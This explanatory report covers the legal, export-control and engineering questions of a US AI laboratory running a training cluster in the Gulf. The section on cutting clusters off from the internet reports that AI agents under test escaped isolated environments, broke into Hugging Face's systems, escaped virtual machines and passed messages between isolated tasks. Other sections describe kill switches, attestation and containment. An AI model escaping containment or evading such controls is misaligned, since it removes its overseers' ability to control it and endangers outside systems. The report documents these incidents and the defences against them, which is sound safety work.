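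A company can owe some tax in a country where it isn't resident. It has a permanent establishment in another country if it does business through a fixed place there, or if a dependent agent regularly makes its contracts there. A permanent establishment affects the company's corporate tax in both countries and can bring wage tax obligations, according to PwC (2025). Under the OECD's commentary, servers can count as a fixed place even without staff, if the company owns or leases them and operates them itself. Buying an ordinary hosting service usually isn't enough. The laboratory probably doesn't have a permanent establishment through the cluster while the cloud company runs it, but the risk is higher if the laboratory takes over the operation.

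Staff who work from home can also create a fixed place of business. The OECD (2025) revised its guidance on this in November 2025. The new guidance sets a threshold of 50% of working time and requires a commercial reason, according to International Tax Review's *2025 updates to the OECD Model Tax Convention*. An engineer who worked mostly from a flat near the cluster, because the laboratory needed someone close to its suppliers, could create a tax bill. The update does not change the rules on dependent agents, according to an article on Mondaq.

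### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act can apply to a company wherever it makes its decisions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the act binds anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if they are established outside it. It also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. The act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so training a model in the Gulf would probably not bring the laboratory under it, but selling the finished model in the EU would.

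Article 54 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a company from outside the EU to appoint a representative there by written mandate before it sells a general-purpose model. The representative's duties include checking that the provider has prepared its technical documentation, keeping a copy for ten years and giving regulators the information they ask for. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, they must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 22* sets out a similar duty for providers of high-risk systems.

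European officials can write to the representative, but the act doesn't require the provider to hand over any control of the model, and the representative's main independent power is to resign.

The amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), in force since July, did not change these rules on scope and representatives. But they gave the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in its group. The laboratory therefore could not avoid that supervision by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another.

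### A board that approves everything

Suppose the laboratory's board meets in California, but the managers in the Gulf write every proposal about the cluster and the board has never turned one down. Two tax cases suggest how a court might decide where the real decisions happen.

In *Wood v Holden* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that a Dutch company was not resident in the UK because its directors in the Netherlands had made the decision themselves, even though advisers elsewhere had prepared the papers they signed. In *Bywater Investments* (2016), the High Court of Australia treated companies with directors abroad as Australian residents because those directors had rubber-stamped the decisions of an accountant in Sydney.

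A long run of approvals doesn't prove that the laboratory's board is a façade. The laboratory would have stronger evidence that the board makes the decisions if the minutes showed directors asking questions and changing proposals, and if it had people in California who knew enough to check what the site managers told them. If the directors approved a billion-dollar contract in five minutes without reading it, a court could reasonably conclude that the managers had made the decision.

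Even a conscientious board might not prevent a permanent establishment. Under the OECD's current model treaty, an agent can create one by habitually playing the principal role in contracts that the company routinely concludes without material changes. Not every treaty uses this wording, but where it applies, signing the contracts in California wouldn't help much if the site managers had negotiated them all.

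Within the EU, such a board could also make it unclear which regulator is in charge. If a cloud company's board met in Dublin and approved whatever its managers in Finland proposed, the Irish and Finnish regulators could disagree about where the company predominantly took its cyber-risk decisions. Under the GDPR, the Finnish managers might in effect decide how to use personal data but need the Dublin board's approval to spend any money. On a strict reading of the European Data Protection Board's opinion, neither office might then qualify as the main establishment, because neither would both make the decisions and have the power to implement them.

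### A director with a title and no power

Suppose the cloud company appoints a local resident as a director of its Gulf subsidiary and tells them not to sign anything without calling its US office. The director has no budget, staff or passwords.

If the subsidiary also has no real business of its own, critics would call it a letterbox company. The European Data Protection Board's opinion makes much the same objection, though without using that term, when it rules out "forum shopping", where a company picks its regulator by naming a convenient office. An EU office run by this director could not be the main establishment under the GDPR, whatever the organisation chart showed.

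Article 32 of NIS2 (EUR-Lex) requires member states to ensure that anyone who acts as the legal representative of an "essential" entity, a category that includes large cloud companies, has the power to make it comply with the directive. Member states must also make it possible to hold that person liable for failing in this duty. A director who needs approval from Seattle before signing anything has little power to ensure compliance. To follow the directive, the company would have to give the director that power or appoint a different representative.

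### The argument for keeping legal authority at home

The Californian laboratory could defend its plan by arguing that it needs a single chain of command, that its lawyers at home know the law that governs most of its decisions, and that officers in California are beyond the host state's reach.

A single chain of command, with one office in charge, matters most when two governments give contradictory orders. If a lawyer in California and a director in the Gulf could both respond on the laboratory's behalf, officials would approach whichever was easier to persuade, and the cloud company's administrators might not know whose instructions to follow.

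Police can arrest local staff over decisions made in California. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, because the messaging service WhatsApp had not handed over data in a drugs investigation. Facebook owned WhatsApp but ran it separately, and WhatsApp replied that it could not provide information it didn't have. A judge ordered Dzodan's release the next day.

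EU penalties can also fall on both the company and its managers. For serious breaches of NIS2, the maximum fine that national law sets for essential entities must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If an essential entity ignores an order to fix its failings, regulators must also be able to seek to have its chief executive or legal representative banned from managing it until it complies.

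Under the laboratory's written instructions, technicians call California about almost everything. The instructions should also give them permission to open the door to a police officer with a warrant, and the number of a local lawyer who will answer at any hour.

American law governs the laboratory's export licences and any warrant under the CLOUD Act, and probably its contract with the cloud company. Lawyers in California are likely to know that law better than anyone in the Gulf. But the host state's law governs searches of the data centre, the employment of local staff and the powers of the local police.

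Lawyers at home can easily get such rules wrong, even if they know related ones. A Californian lawyer who had learned that, under the GDPR, a company that takes its decisions outside the EU has no main establishment there might wrongly assume the same of NIS2. The French regulator's question in 2023 shows that even specialists in Europe could read the GDPR differently. The laboratory can reduce this risk by hiring local lawyers to advise it, without giving them the right to decide, but this only helps if someone in California asks for their advice in time.

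Keeping officers in California protects them from arrest as long as they stay out of the host state and any country that might extradite them, but it doesn't protect the company's property or its affiliates. In August 2024 X, the social network, closed its Brazilian office and said a Supreme Court judge had threatened to arrest its legal representative there. The judge then blocked X across the country for failing to name a replacement. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls, to secure payment of X's fines. X appointed a representative and paid the fines, and the service returned in October.

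Under Article 26 of the EU's NIS2 Directive, regulators may take legal action against a foreign company itself even if it has appointed a representative. If the company offers services in the EU without an establishment or representative there, any member state where it offers them may take action.

The laboratory has little in the Gulf to seize, so a host state that wanted to pressure it would probably start with the cloud company.

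## Engineering leadership from a distance

A lawyer in California can refuse to let the Gulf state use the laboratory's cluster, but the refusal has little effect if the people on site can run the machines without help from California. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, calls this practical control operational sovereignty, meaning the ability to observe a system, make and check decisions about it, and act on them within physical limits. To lead the engineering from California, the laboratory has to do all of this from about 13,000 kilometres away.

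### From approving a run to stopping it

| Step | Can people do it from home? | What someone on site may have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a training run | Yes | Report how much power and cooling is available |
| Scheduling it | Yes | Warn of any limit on electricity use |
| Loading data and model weights | Usually | Plug in disks, if the files are too large to send by cable |
| Granting administrator access | Yes for the software, no for the building | Check identity cards and hand out keys to the hall |
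| Changing software | Usually | Connect to a machine by hand, if an update has cut it off from the network |
| Replacing failed parts | No, it needs people in both places | Swap the part, after engineers at home take the machine out of service and before they test it |
| Stopping work | Yes, and people on site can also do it alone | Cut the power, if the software command fails |

Even approving a run depends on figures from the site. According to Cruzes, training makes electricity demand swing rapidly, and racks drawing more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts produce more heat than air cooling alone can practically remove. The local company presumably owns the power and cooling sensors. If it reports in August that it can cool only four-fifths of the chips, the chief engineers in California can ask for evidence, but they will have to plan around that figure in the meantime. They can't easily move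 the run, because training is the least portable of the three kinds of AI work Cruzes compares.

Before any weights are loaded, someone has to decide whether they should go abroad. In its security policy for international sites, OpenAI accepts that some advanced models may be too risky for certain locations, and promises to evaluate the risks before each deployment of a new model.

A model's weights are small enough to send by cable. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry in about half an hour. Sending ten petabytes of video over the same link would take three months, so the laboratory might ship encrypted disks instead.

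Engineers in California can create and delete every administrator account on the cluster. Technicians in the Gulf may need a limited account to run diagnostic tests, but that account doesn't have to let them open the laboratory's files. OpenAI promises in its policy that nobody will gain access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval, and a guard can hold a key to the hall without having any of that access.

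Software changes rarely require a visit. Most servers contain a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart the machine or reinstall its software over the network, even after the main system has crashed. A technician has to repair the server on site if a faulty update disables this remote access as well.

Failed hardware is the main reason to keep technicians nearby. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, but technicians still have to replace failed processors in person.

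### Tools for keeping control at home

Engineers use five main tools to keep effective control of a distant cluster. Each depends on some assumption about the people who have custody of the machines.

The first is a control plane run by staff at home. OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November 2026, partly fills this role for research in which a model generates output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. A researcher who wants to run an AI agent needs an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe. The job then obtains an identification number from Control Room and attaches it to every request it makes to a model. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.

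OpenAI put this check in the inference engines because there are few of them and they work similarly, whereas researchers constantly rewrite their own code. If someone withdraws a job's permission, the job's other processes may keep running but get no more output from the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

A laboratory could use the same design to authorise jobs in the Gulf from California. This works only if the machines in the hall still run the software that requests authorisation. A custodian with skilled engineers and enough time could wipe the machines and install other software, but would not get the model if the laboratory had encrypted the weights.

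Two-person approval is meant to stop a single careless, dishonest or frightened administrator from making a serious change. One person proposes the change and another must approve it before the control plane carries it out. If both are in California, the Gulf police can't force either of them to act. If one is in the Gulf, the host state could block changes through that person but couldn't make any. The rule covers only actions that go through the software, so it depends on the custodian not bypassing it by working on the machines directly.

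Encryption keys held at home protect files on the disks. When a job starts, a server in California sends the machines the key they need to read the weights. But a chip can't train a model while its weights are encrypted, so the machine must keep them decrypted in memory while it works. Holding the keys at home therefore protects the weights during a job only if the custodian can't read the memory of a running machine.

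Confidential computing is meant to make that assumption safer. The processor sets aside a protected area, encrypts data whenever they leave it for ordinary memory, and blocks access even by the machine's own administrators. The laboratory then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that the custodian can't defeat the hardware. Manufacturers' guarantees usually exclude some forms of physical tampering, so guards and cameras still matter. In the hypothetical case, the local company employs the guards, so the laboratory would be relying on the custodian's own employees to stop the custodian from tampering. The laboratory could reduce this problem by paying for its own cameras and inspectors.

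Remote attestation is a machine's cryptographic proof of what it is running. It works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and vouches for the public key that matches it.
2. As the machine starts, the chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. Changing a single character of the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The laboratory's server in California sends the machine a random number.
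4. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprints and sends them back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. If they match, it releases the key to the weights.

Attestation is reliable only if the custodian hasn't extracted the signing key from the chip and someone in California knows which software versions belong on the approved list. A correct fingerprint shows that the machine loaded software the laboratory approved, but that software may still contain a flaw.

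OpenAI's policy for sites abroad refers to "hardware-backed security" and "strong cryptographic safeguards", without specifying which of these tools the company will use.

### Whether access and keys amount to control

The argument for leading the engineering from home is that control can stay there, because whoever holds the administrator access and the keys decides what the cluster does, and a company can hold both in its home state.

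Control of access and keys may not decide everything, because the local company physically possesses the hardware and can still cut the power. If a training run has cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a credible threat to do so may be enough to make the laboratory negotiate about what it trains next.

The laboratory also needs local technicians, and how urgently it needs them depends on what breaks. At the rate Meta reported, a cluster of 16,000 chips would have about six hardware interruptions a day. If a third of these each disabled an eight-chip server until someone repaired it, the cluster would lose 16 chips a day during a technicians' strike, or about 1% of its capacity every ten days. With some spare servers, the run could continue for weeks. But if a cooling pump failed during the strike, the machines might have to shut down within minutes.

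A company that holds access and keys at home depends on its network links to the machines abroad. In September 2025, cuts to undersea cables in the Red Sea slowed traffic through the Middle East on Microsoft's Azure cloud, although Microsoft rerouted it. A complete break would leave the company unable to send commands or keys, so its engineers have to decide beforehand what the machines should do if that happens.

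According to Raj, OpenAI designed Control Room to refuse every request for model output when the service is unavailable. This is safer for containing a model but could be expensive for a cluster that depends on a long cable. Epoch AI's estimate of $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, spread evenly over five years, comes to about $170,000 an hour. Keeping a working copy of the control plane in the Gulf would let the run continue if the cable broke, but it might also let the host state keep the run going against the wishes of OpenAI's leaders in California.

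A permission that expires is a compromise between the two. The control plane in California could authorise the Gulf machines to continue an approved job for 12 hours, but not to start another. It would renew the permission every few minutes while the link works, so a short fault would not interrupt the run. If the host state cut the cable to block a halt order, the job could continue for at most 12 more hours. The custodian must not be able to tamper with the clock or the software that enforces the limit, so the laboratory would still need attestation and protected hardware.

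Time zones are easier to deal with, because the laboratory can solve the problem by paying for more staff. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, so the laboratory needs at least five people for each post, allowing for holidays and illness. It could save on night shifts by giving an office in London access to the cluster, but British courts and police could then pressure the staff there.

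Engineers can make some decisions in advance. For example, they can set temperature limits at which the machines slow down or shut off, so the decision remains theirs even if the technicians can't reach them. This works only for problems the engineers have foreseen.

The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the laboratory can decide from California which work the cluster may do, as long as the protections hold. The laboratory can't guarantee that the cluster will keep doing that work. Even this conclusion assumes that the people giving approval understand what they are approving.

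### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department required anyone handling the data involved to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft relied on a global workforce, so it hired Americans with security clearances as "digital escorts" to act as intermediaries between the foreign engineers and the systems.

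An engineer in China would file an online ticket to take on a repair, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two then met on a video call, where the engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort copied the commands into the government's cloud.

This formally kept both access and authority at home, because the escort had the clearance, entered every command and could end the session at any time. But many escorts couldn't tell what the commands did. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one said. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, advertised the job from $18 an hour, requiring a security clearance but listing particular technical skills only as desirable. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China.

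An escort who can't recognise a harmful command has grounds to refuse it only when something looks wrong even to a layperson. In practice, the engineers in China chose what the Americans typed. Nobody could lawfully overrule the escorts, but their authority had become nominal because they had so little basis for using it.

Microsoft and several people who had worked on the programme defended it. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice-president, said that escorts were trained for their role and that audit logs, which record activity on a system, could reveal problems. Microsoft told ProPublica that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it also used automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who helped build the system, said the escort's presence provided "a recording and a witness",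 and thought that foreign engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. But he acknowledged that an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

A recording helps investigators afterwards, and the prospect of being recorded may deter some people, but neither stops a harmful command from taking effect. The escort who spoke to ProPublica was confident that Microsoft would eventually catch an attack, but had no idea whether it would do so before the damage was done. ProPublica reported no known attack through the programme, but noted that it was difficult to know whether one had occurred.

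The weakness was foreseeable. Federal guidelines for maintenance inside government offices already recommended that escorts be "technically qualified". Defense Department officials had also raised the possibility of Microsoft hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly, according to Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them. He said the labour costs would have made the move too expensive for the government, and called escorts "the path of least resistance".

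Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's cloud the same month, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" to the company, an investigation into the work of its China-based staff and an outside audit of the programme. ProPublica reported that the letter was milder than a formal notice, which could have led to the end of Microsoft's contracts. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the escort system to the government, but according to ProPublica, the security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers.

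The department's new requirements, issued in September 2025, barred staff from adversarial countries and required escorts to be technically qualified in the system they gave access to. Cloud companies also had to log who the escort and the engineer were, their countries of origin, the commands they executed and the settings they changed, according to details published by ProPublica. In December 2025 President Trump signed a law requiring the defence secretary to bar people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud. The law also required a briefing to Congress by 1 June 2026 and yearly briefings for the next three years. When it passed, the department did not respond to a question about the status of its investigation and audit.

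Engineers from other countries may still work under escort. Hegseth wrote in July that no foreign engineer should ever maintain the department's systems, but a month later the department said it might accept the risk, depending partly on the engineer's country of origin. This could be reasonable if the escort is qualified. Nationality rules alone would not have solved the problem, because the escorts already had the required nationality.

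The Californian laboratory would reverse this arrangement, with its best software engineers at home and its machines in the Gulf. A technician there who types commands on the engineers' instructions would have the escort's role, but the engineers would be the ones the laboratory trusts. The laboratory would still have to check what the technician actually typed.

Remote approval is risky when people in the Gulf understand the work better than the approver in California. A technician might propose new firmware, the low-level software built into a device, for the cooling pumps or network switches. An approver who knows only how to train models will probably approve it without being able to judge it. The same could happen with the training software if the laboratory moved its strongest cluster engineers to the Gulf and left managers in California to sign off their changes. The managers would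 still have the authority to reject a change, but would lack the expertise to know when they should.

The Pentagon's requirement suggests a sensible rule for the laboratory: only someone who could explain a change should be able to approve it. For the cooling system this may mean hiring a specialist in California, or paying an independent one to review the changes. It also means limiting how many approvals one person handles in a day, since even an expert who gets hundreds of requests will stop reading them.

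### Cutting the cluster off from the internet

The connection that remote engineers need can also let a model escape. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then tightened its research environments by isolating risky work from the internet, removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing the number of permanent access rights. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

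These measures weren't enough. In September another OpenAI model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no connection, and the company paused its most advanced training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company strengthened containment. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and they learn to search and browse using an "offline world" of stored web pages. Anthropic had cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations about two weeks earlier, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*.

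Cutting off a model's internet access is different from cutting off the whole data centre. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that fully isolating the data centres would in effect mean placing research teams inside them, in Iowa or wherever else they were. He considered this a huge burden and doubted the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*.

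According to an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, also cited by UNN, isolation is awkward because training runs need access to various tools and resources, and thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test the environments in which models learn. On a disconnected cluster, someone would have to bring each change into the building and carry the results out.

OpenAI chose a compromise: researchers still direct experiments remotely, but the models have no internet access. This depends on keeping the models from using the researchers' connections. After the July incident, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. An engineer in another country needs these same services to monitor a cluster, diagnose failures and log in. When the company set AI agents to look for weaknesses, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services that let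 them reach the internet to a limited extent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI said it had since patched software and tightened network restrictions.

A one-way connection would not solve the problem. Some equipment lets data travel in only one direction. If the laboratory used it to send commands into the cluster and let nothing out, its engineers could not see whether the commands had worked. If data could only leave, they could watch the run but not change it, and a model might still be able to send information out.

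Moving everyone into the data centre would not remove every risk. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that OpenAI's agents also escaped from the virtual machines meant to separate them from the underlying computers, and found a way to pass messages between supposedly isolated tasks. These weaknesses are inside the cluster, so an engineer has to fix them whether or not the cluster is connected to an outside network.

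Fully isolating a cluster abroad would better protect the laboratory against its own model, but it would also leave the laboratory more exposed to the host state. Adler's example of Iowa doesn't include this risk, because a research team that moves there from California stays under the same federal government. If the laboratory moved its team to the Gulf, the host state's police could reach the people who know how to run the model, along with any passwords and keys they needed on site.

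The laboratory could limit that exposure by sending a small team that can adjust experiments but can't copy the weights, and by requiring a second approval from home for anything more serious. But an approval from California needs some channel into the building, even if only a telephone call to someone who types in a code. If a model is dangerous enough to require complete disconnection, the laboratory may do better to train it in the United States, where its engineers can work beside the machines without entering another country's jurisdiction.

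## Export compliance

Export compliance means making sure that each shipment of chips to the Gulf, and each user and use of them, has whatever permission US law requires. The main rules are BIS's Export Administration Regulations, which continue to apply after the chips have left the United States. In the hypothetical case, most of the duties fall on the cloud company because it owns the chips, but the Californian laboratory's use of its rented capacity can also require a licence.

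### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, so a company that sends processors to its own data centre abroad is exporting them, even if it sells nothing. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* covers a change in end use or end user within a single foreign country, even if the chips stay where they are.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the Gulf cluster |
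|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States | The cloud company ships processors from Texas |
| Re-export | Sending an item from one foreign country to another | A technician sends faulty processors to a repair centre in Malaysia |
| In-country transfer | Changing an item's end use or end user within one foreign country | The cloud company sells some of the processors to a local bank |
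| End user | The person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item | The company that runs the processors, not the freight company that delivers them |
| Knowledge | Awareness that something is true or highly probable | A manager sees signs that a customer belongs to a Chinese group and avoids asking |

Most of Nvidia's processors come from factories in Taiwan and may never pass through the United States. US export rules still cover them, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. These chips remain subject to the rules even after a foreign manufacturer builds them into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

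The definition of knowledge is broad so that companies can't escape liability by not asking questions. BIS can infer that someone was aware of a fact if they consciously disregarded or deliberately avoided the evidence.

### Sharing technology with foreign nationals

An export can also happen within the United States. If an employee in a California office gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the regulations treat this as an export to the country where the recipient most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawyers call this a deemed export. US permanent residents and certain refugees don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

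BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers conversations, written exchanges and inspections that reveal controlled technology, because people can carry knowledge across a border much more easily than a rack of servers. Once an engineer has learned how to make a controlled chip, customs officers can't take the knowledge back. Using a password or key to release the technology requires the same permission as exporting it.

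Suppose a Chinese citizen works at the laboratory on a temporary visa, and a colleague shows them confidential design documents for an advanced processor. The colleague has exported the technology to China, even though both are in California. If a company in the Gulf showed the same documents to an Indian technician, that would be a re-export to India.

Deemed exports cover only technology and source code, not compiled software, and whether a licence is needed depends on the technology and the person's country. A technician who replaces a processor usually learns nothing about how to design one, so the laboratory can employ foreign technicians without applying for a licence for each. But the rules can still apply to foreign engineers in California, so a compliance officer there needs to know which colleagues may see which documents.

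### Before shipment and after the cluster starts

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts a company should establish before shipping: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do. The compliance officer classifies the processors, because the licence requirement depends on their category. The officer also checks the recipient against government lists of banned companies, then decides whether the shipment needs a licence or qualifies for an exception.

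Export compliance officers look for "red flags", such as a buyer who is reluctant to explain what the product is for, declines the usual installation service or gives a freight company as the final destination. An officer who finds one must investigate. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the company should either abandon the deal or give the facts to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), for example in a licence application, and wait for its response. The company must keep records of its transactions for five years.

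Under this general guidance, a company that has seen no red flags can usually rely on what its customer says. But it can't deliberately stay ignorant, and BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff not to discuss how a customer will use a product. An employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so firms need a way to get such information to senior officials who can judge it.

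Once the cluster is running, the compliance officer mainly watches for changes, such as new customers, a new parent company for an existing customer, or processors leaving the building for repair. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends contracts that prohibit use by restricted companies and let the operator audit a customer and suspend its service. Even a repair request can be a red flag if nobody can establish whether the machine had the licence it needed when it arrived.

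### From a worldwide rule to a list of companies

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of advanced chips worldwide, along with the weights of certain advanced models. The rule divided countries into tiers. Companies that accepted security conditions could still have obtained large clusters, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Most of the requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

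The repeal removed the specific licence requirement for model weights, which makes it easier for the laboratory to send its model to the Gulf. The Commerce Department still has other export powers, which it used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

Older restrictions on chips for the UAE continued after May 2025, so companies still needed licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. Both companies had to meet security and reporting conditions. The department did not publish these, so outsiders can't tell whether they restrict who may administer the clusters or where administrators must work.

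Accounts differ on how far the UAE rule of July 2026 opened access to chips. BIS moved the country into a more favoured group and announced "license-free access" for its government and approved companies, which could suggest that the UAE no longer needed licences. But Holland & Knight lists the UAE among the places where the November 2026 rule imposed a new licence requirement.

Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the official text, settles the matter. The July rule kept the licence requirement for advanced chips and exempted only certain recipients. The ultimate consignee, meaning the party abroad that receives the chips, and every end user must be on the approved list. The list has three parts:

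- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, its cloud company
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries

Anthropic is not on the list. Other companies can ask to join, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Unlisted companies can also apply for an ordinary licence. BIS reviews these applications for the UAE with a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The requirement is therefore much less restrictive than a ban, but it lets Washington examine each deal and refuse it.

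If the laboratory's cluster were in the UAE, the cloud company could be on the approved list while the laboratory was not. The July rule doesn't state whether a tenant that uses the chips only over a network is an end user. If it does count as one, the cloud company could not rely on its own approval to import the laboratory's chips without a licence. The laboratory should ask BIS before signing the lease.

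### Whether G42 becomes an American company

G42 and Core42 have a less secure place on the list than the American companies. Their approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues another notice. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply for approval to keep their status.

The July rule does not define "U.S. companies". The phrase could refer to where a company is incorporated, where its top managers work or who owns it. G42 could register a new parent company in Delaware within days. Moving its headquarters would take much longer, and if the rule required American ownership, Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, would have to give up control.

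If registration in Delaware were enough, G42 could pass the test without changing who controls the chips. The US government would have a company on its own territory to sue or fine, but the same people would run and guard the site.

The deadline could affect Stargate UAE even though OpenAI and Oracle are approved. If G42 receives the chips as their owner, deliveries after 6 April, presumably including replacement processors, would need a licence unless G42 is also approved. The Federal Register text does not require companies to return chips that arrived legally, so the cluster would not have to close on that date.

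### The rule of 19 November 2026

Companies headquartered in China generally couldn't buy the most advanced American chips, but until November 2026 they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, now restricts such rentals. The rule is already binding, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

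The rule concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to or for these companies.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12 million TPP by 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) made the same conversion for newer hardware.

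| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 processor | 15,832 | 758, or 95 servers with eight processors each |
| B200 processor | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 rack of 72 processors | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack of 72 processors | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is only about 0.3% of the computing power that Epoch AI projects for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. It would still restrict a very large training run more than a small one. TPP doesn't depend on how long the chips run, so a customer could apparently use 757 H100s all year without exceeding the threshold. But that customer would need more than three years to match the 54 days of training that Meta did on 16,000 chips.

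A company can't avoid the threshold by dividing its work between linked data centres. These are sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Suppose a robotics company in Singapore has its ultimate parent in Shenzhen. It rents 480 H100s from the cloud company in the Gulf and 130 B200s from the same company in Finland:

- Gulf: 480 × 15,832 = 7,599,360 TPP
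- Finland: 130 × 36,000 = 4,680,000 TPP
- Together: 12,279,360 TPP

Each site is well below the threshold, but if they are linked, the total exceeds it and the cloud company needs a licence. The customer could avoid this by giving up eight B200s. A compliance officer who checked only the Gulf site's records, or only where the customer was registered, would not find the problem.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add together the computing it provides to separate restricted customers. Until BIS clarifies this, the cautious course would be to count the combined total.

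### Customers of customers

The licence requirement can begin long after the chips are delivered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that if the cloud company starts serving a restricted company above the threshold, this change of use counts as an in-country transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. Whoever has the chips needs permission, even if they had no part in the original export. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell recipients in writing that such changes need BIS's permission.

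The rule also covers indirect use, such as when an American customer trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them or provides models to it. In the hypothetical case, the laboratory might train its model in the Gulf and then use the same cluster to answer questions from a Chinese bank. Presumably only the chips answering those questions would count towards the threshold, but the cloud company would need information about the laboratory's customers from its compliance team to work out how many that was.

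Suppliers must get information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The usual guidance lets a company trust its customer when it has seen nothing suspicious, but the new rule treats the data centre's failure to provide enough information as suspicious.

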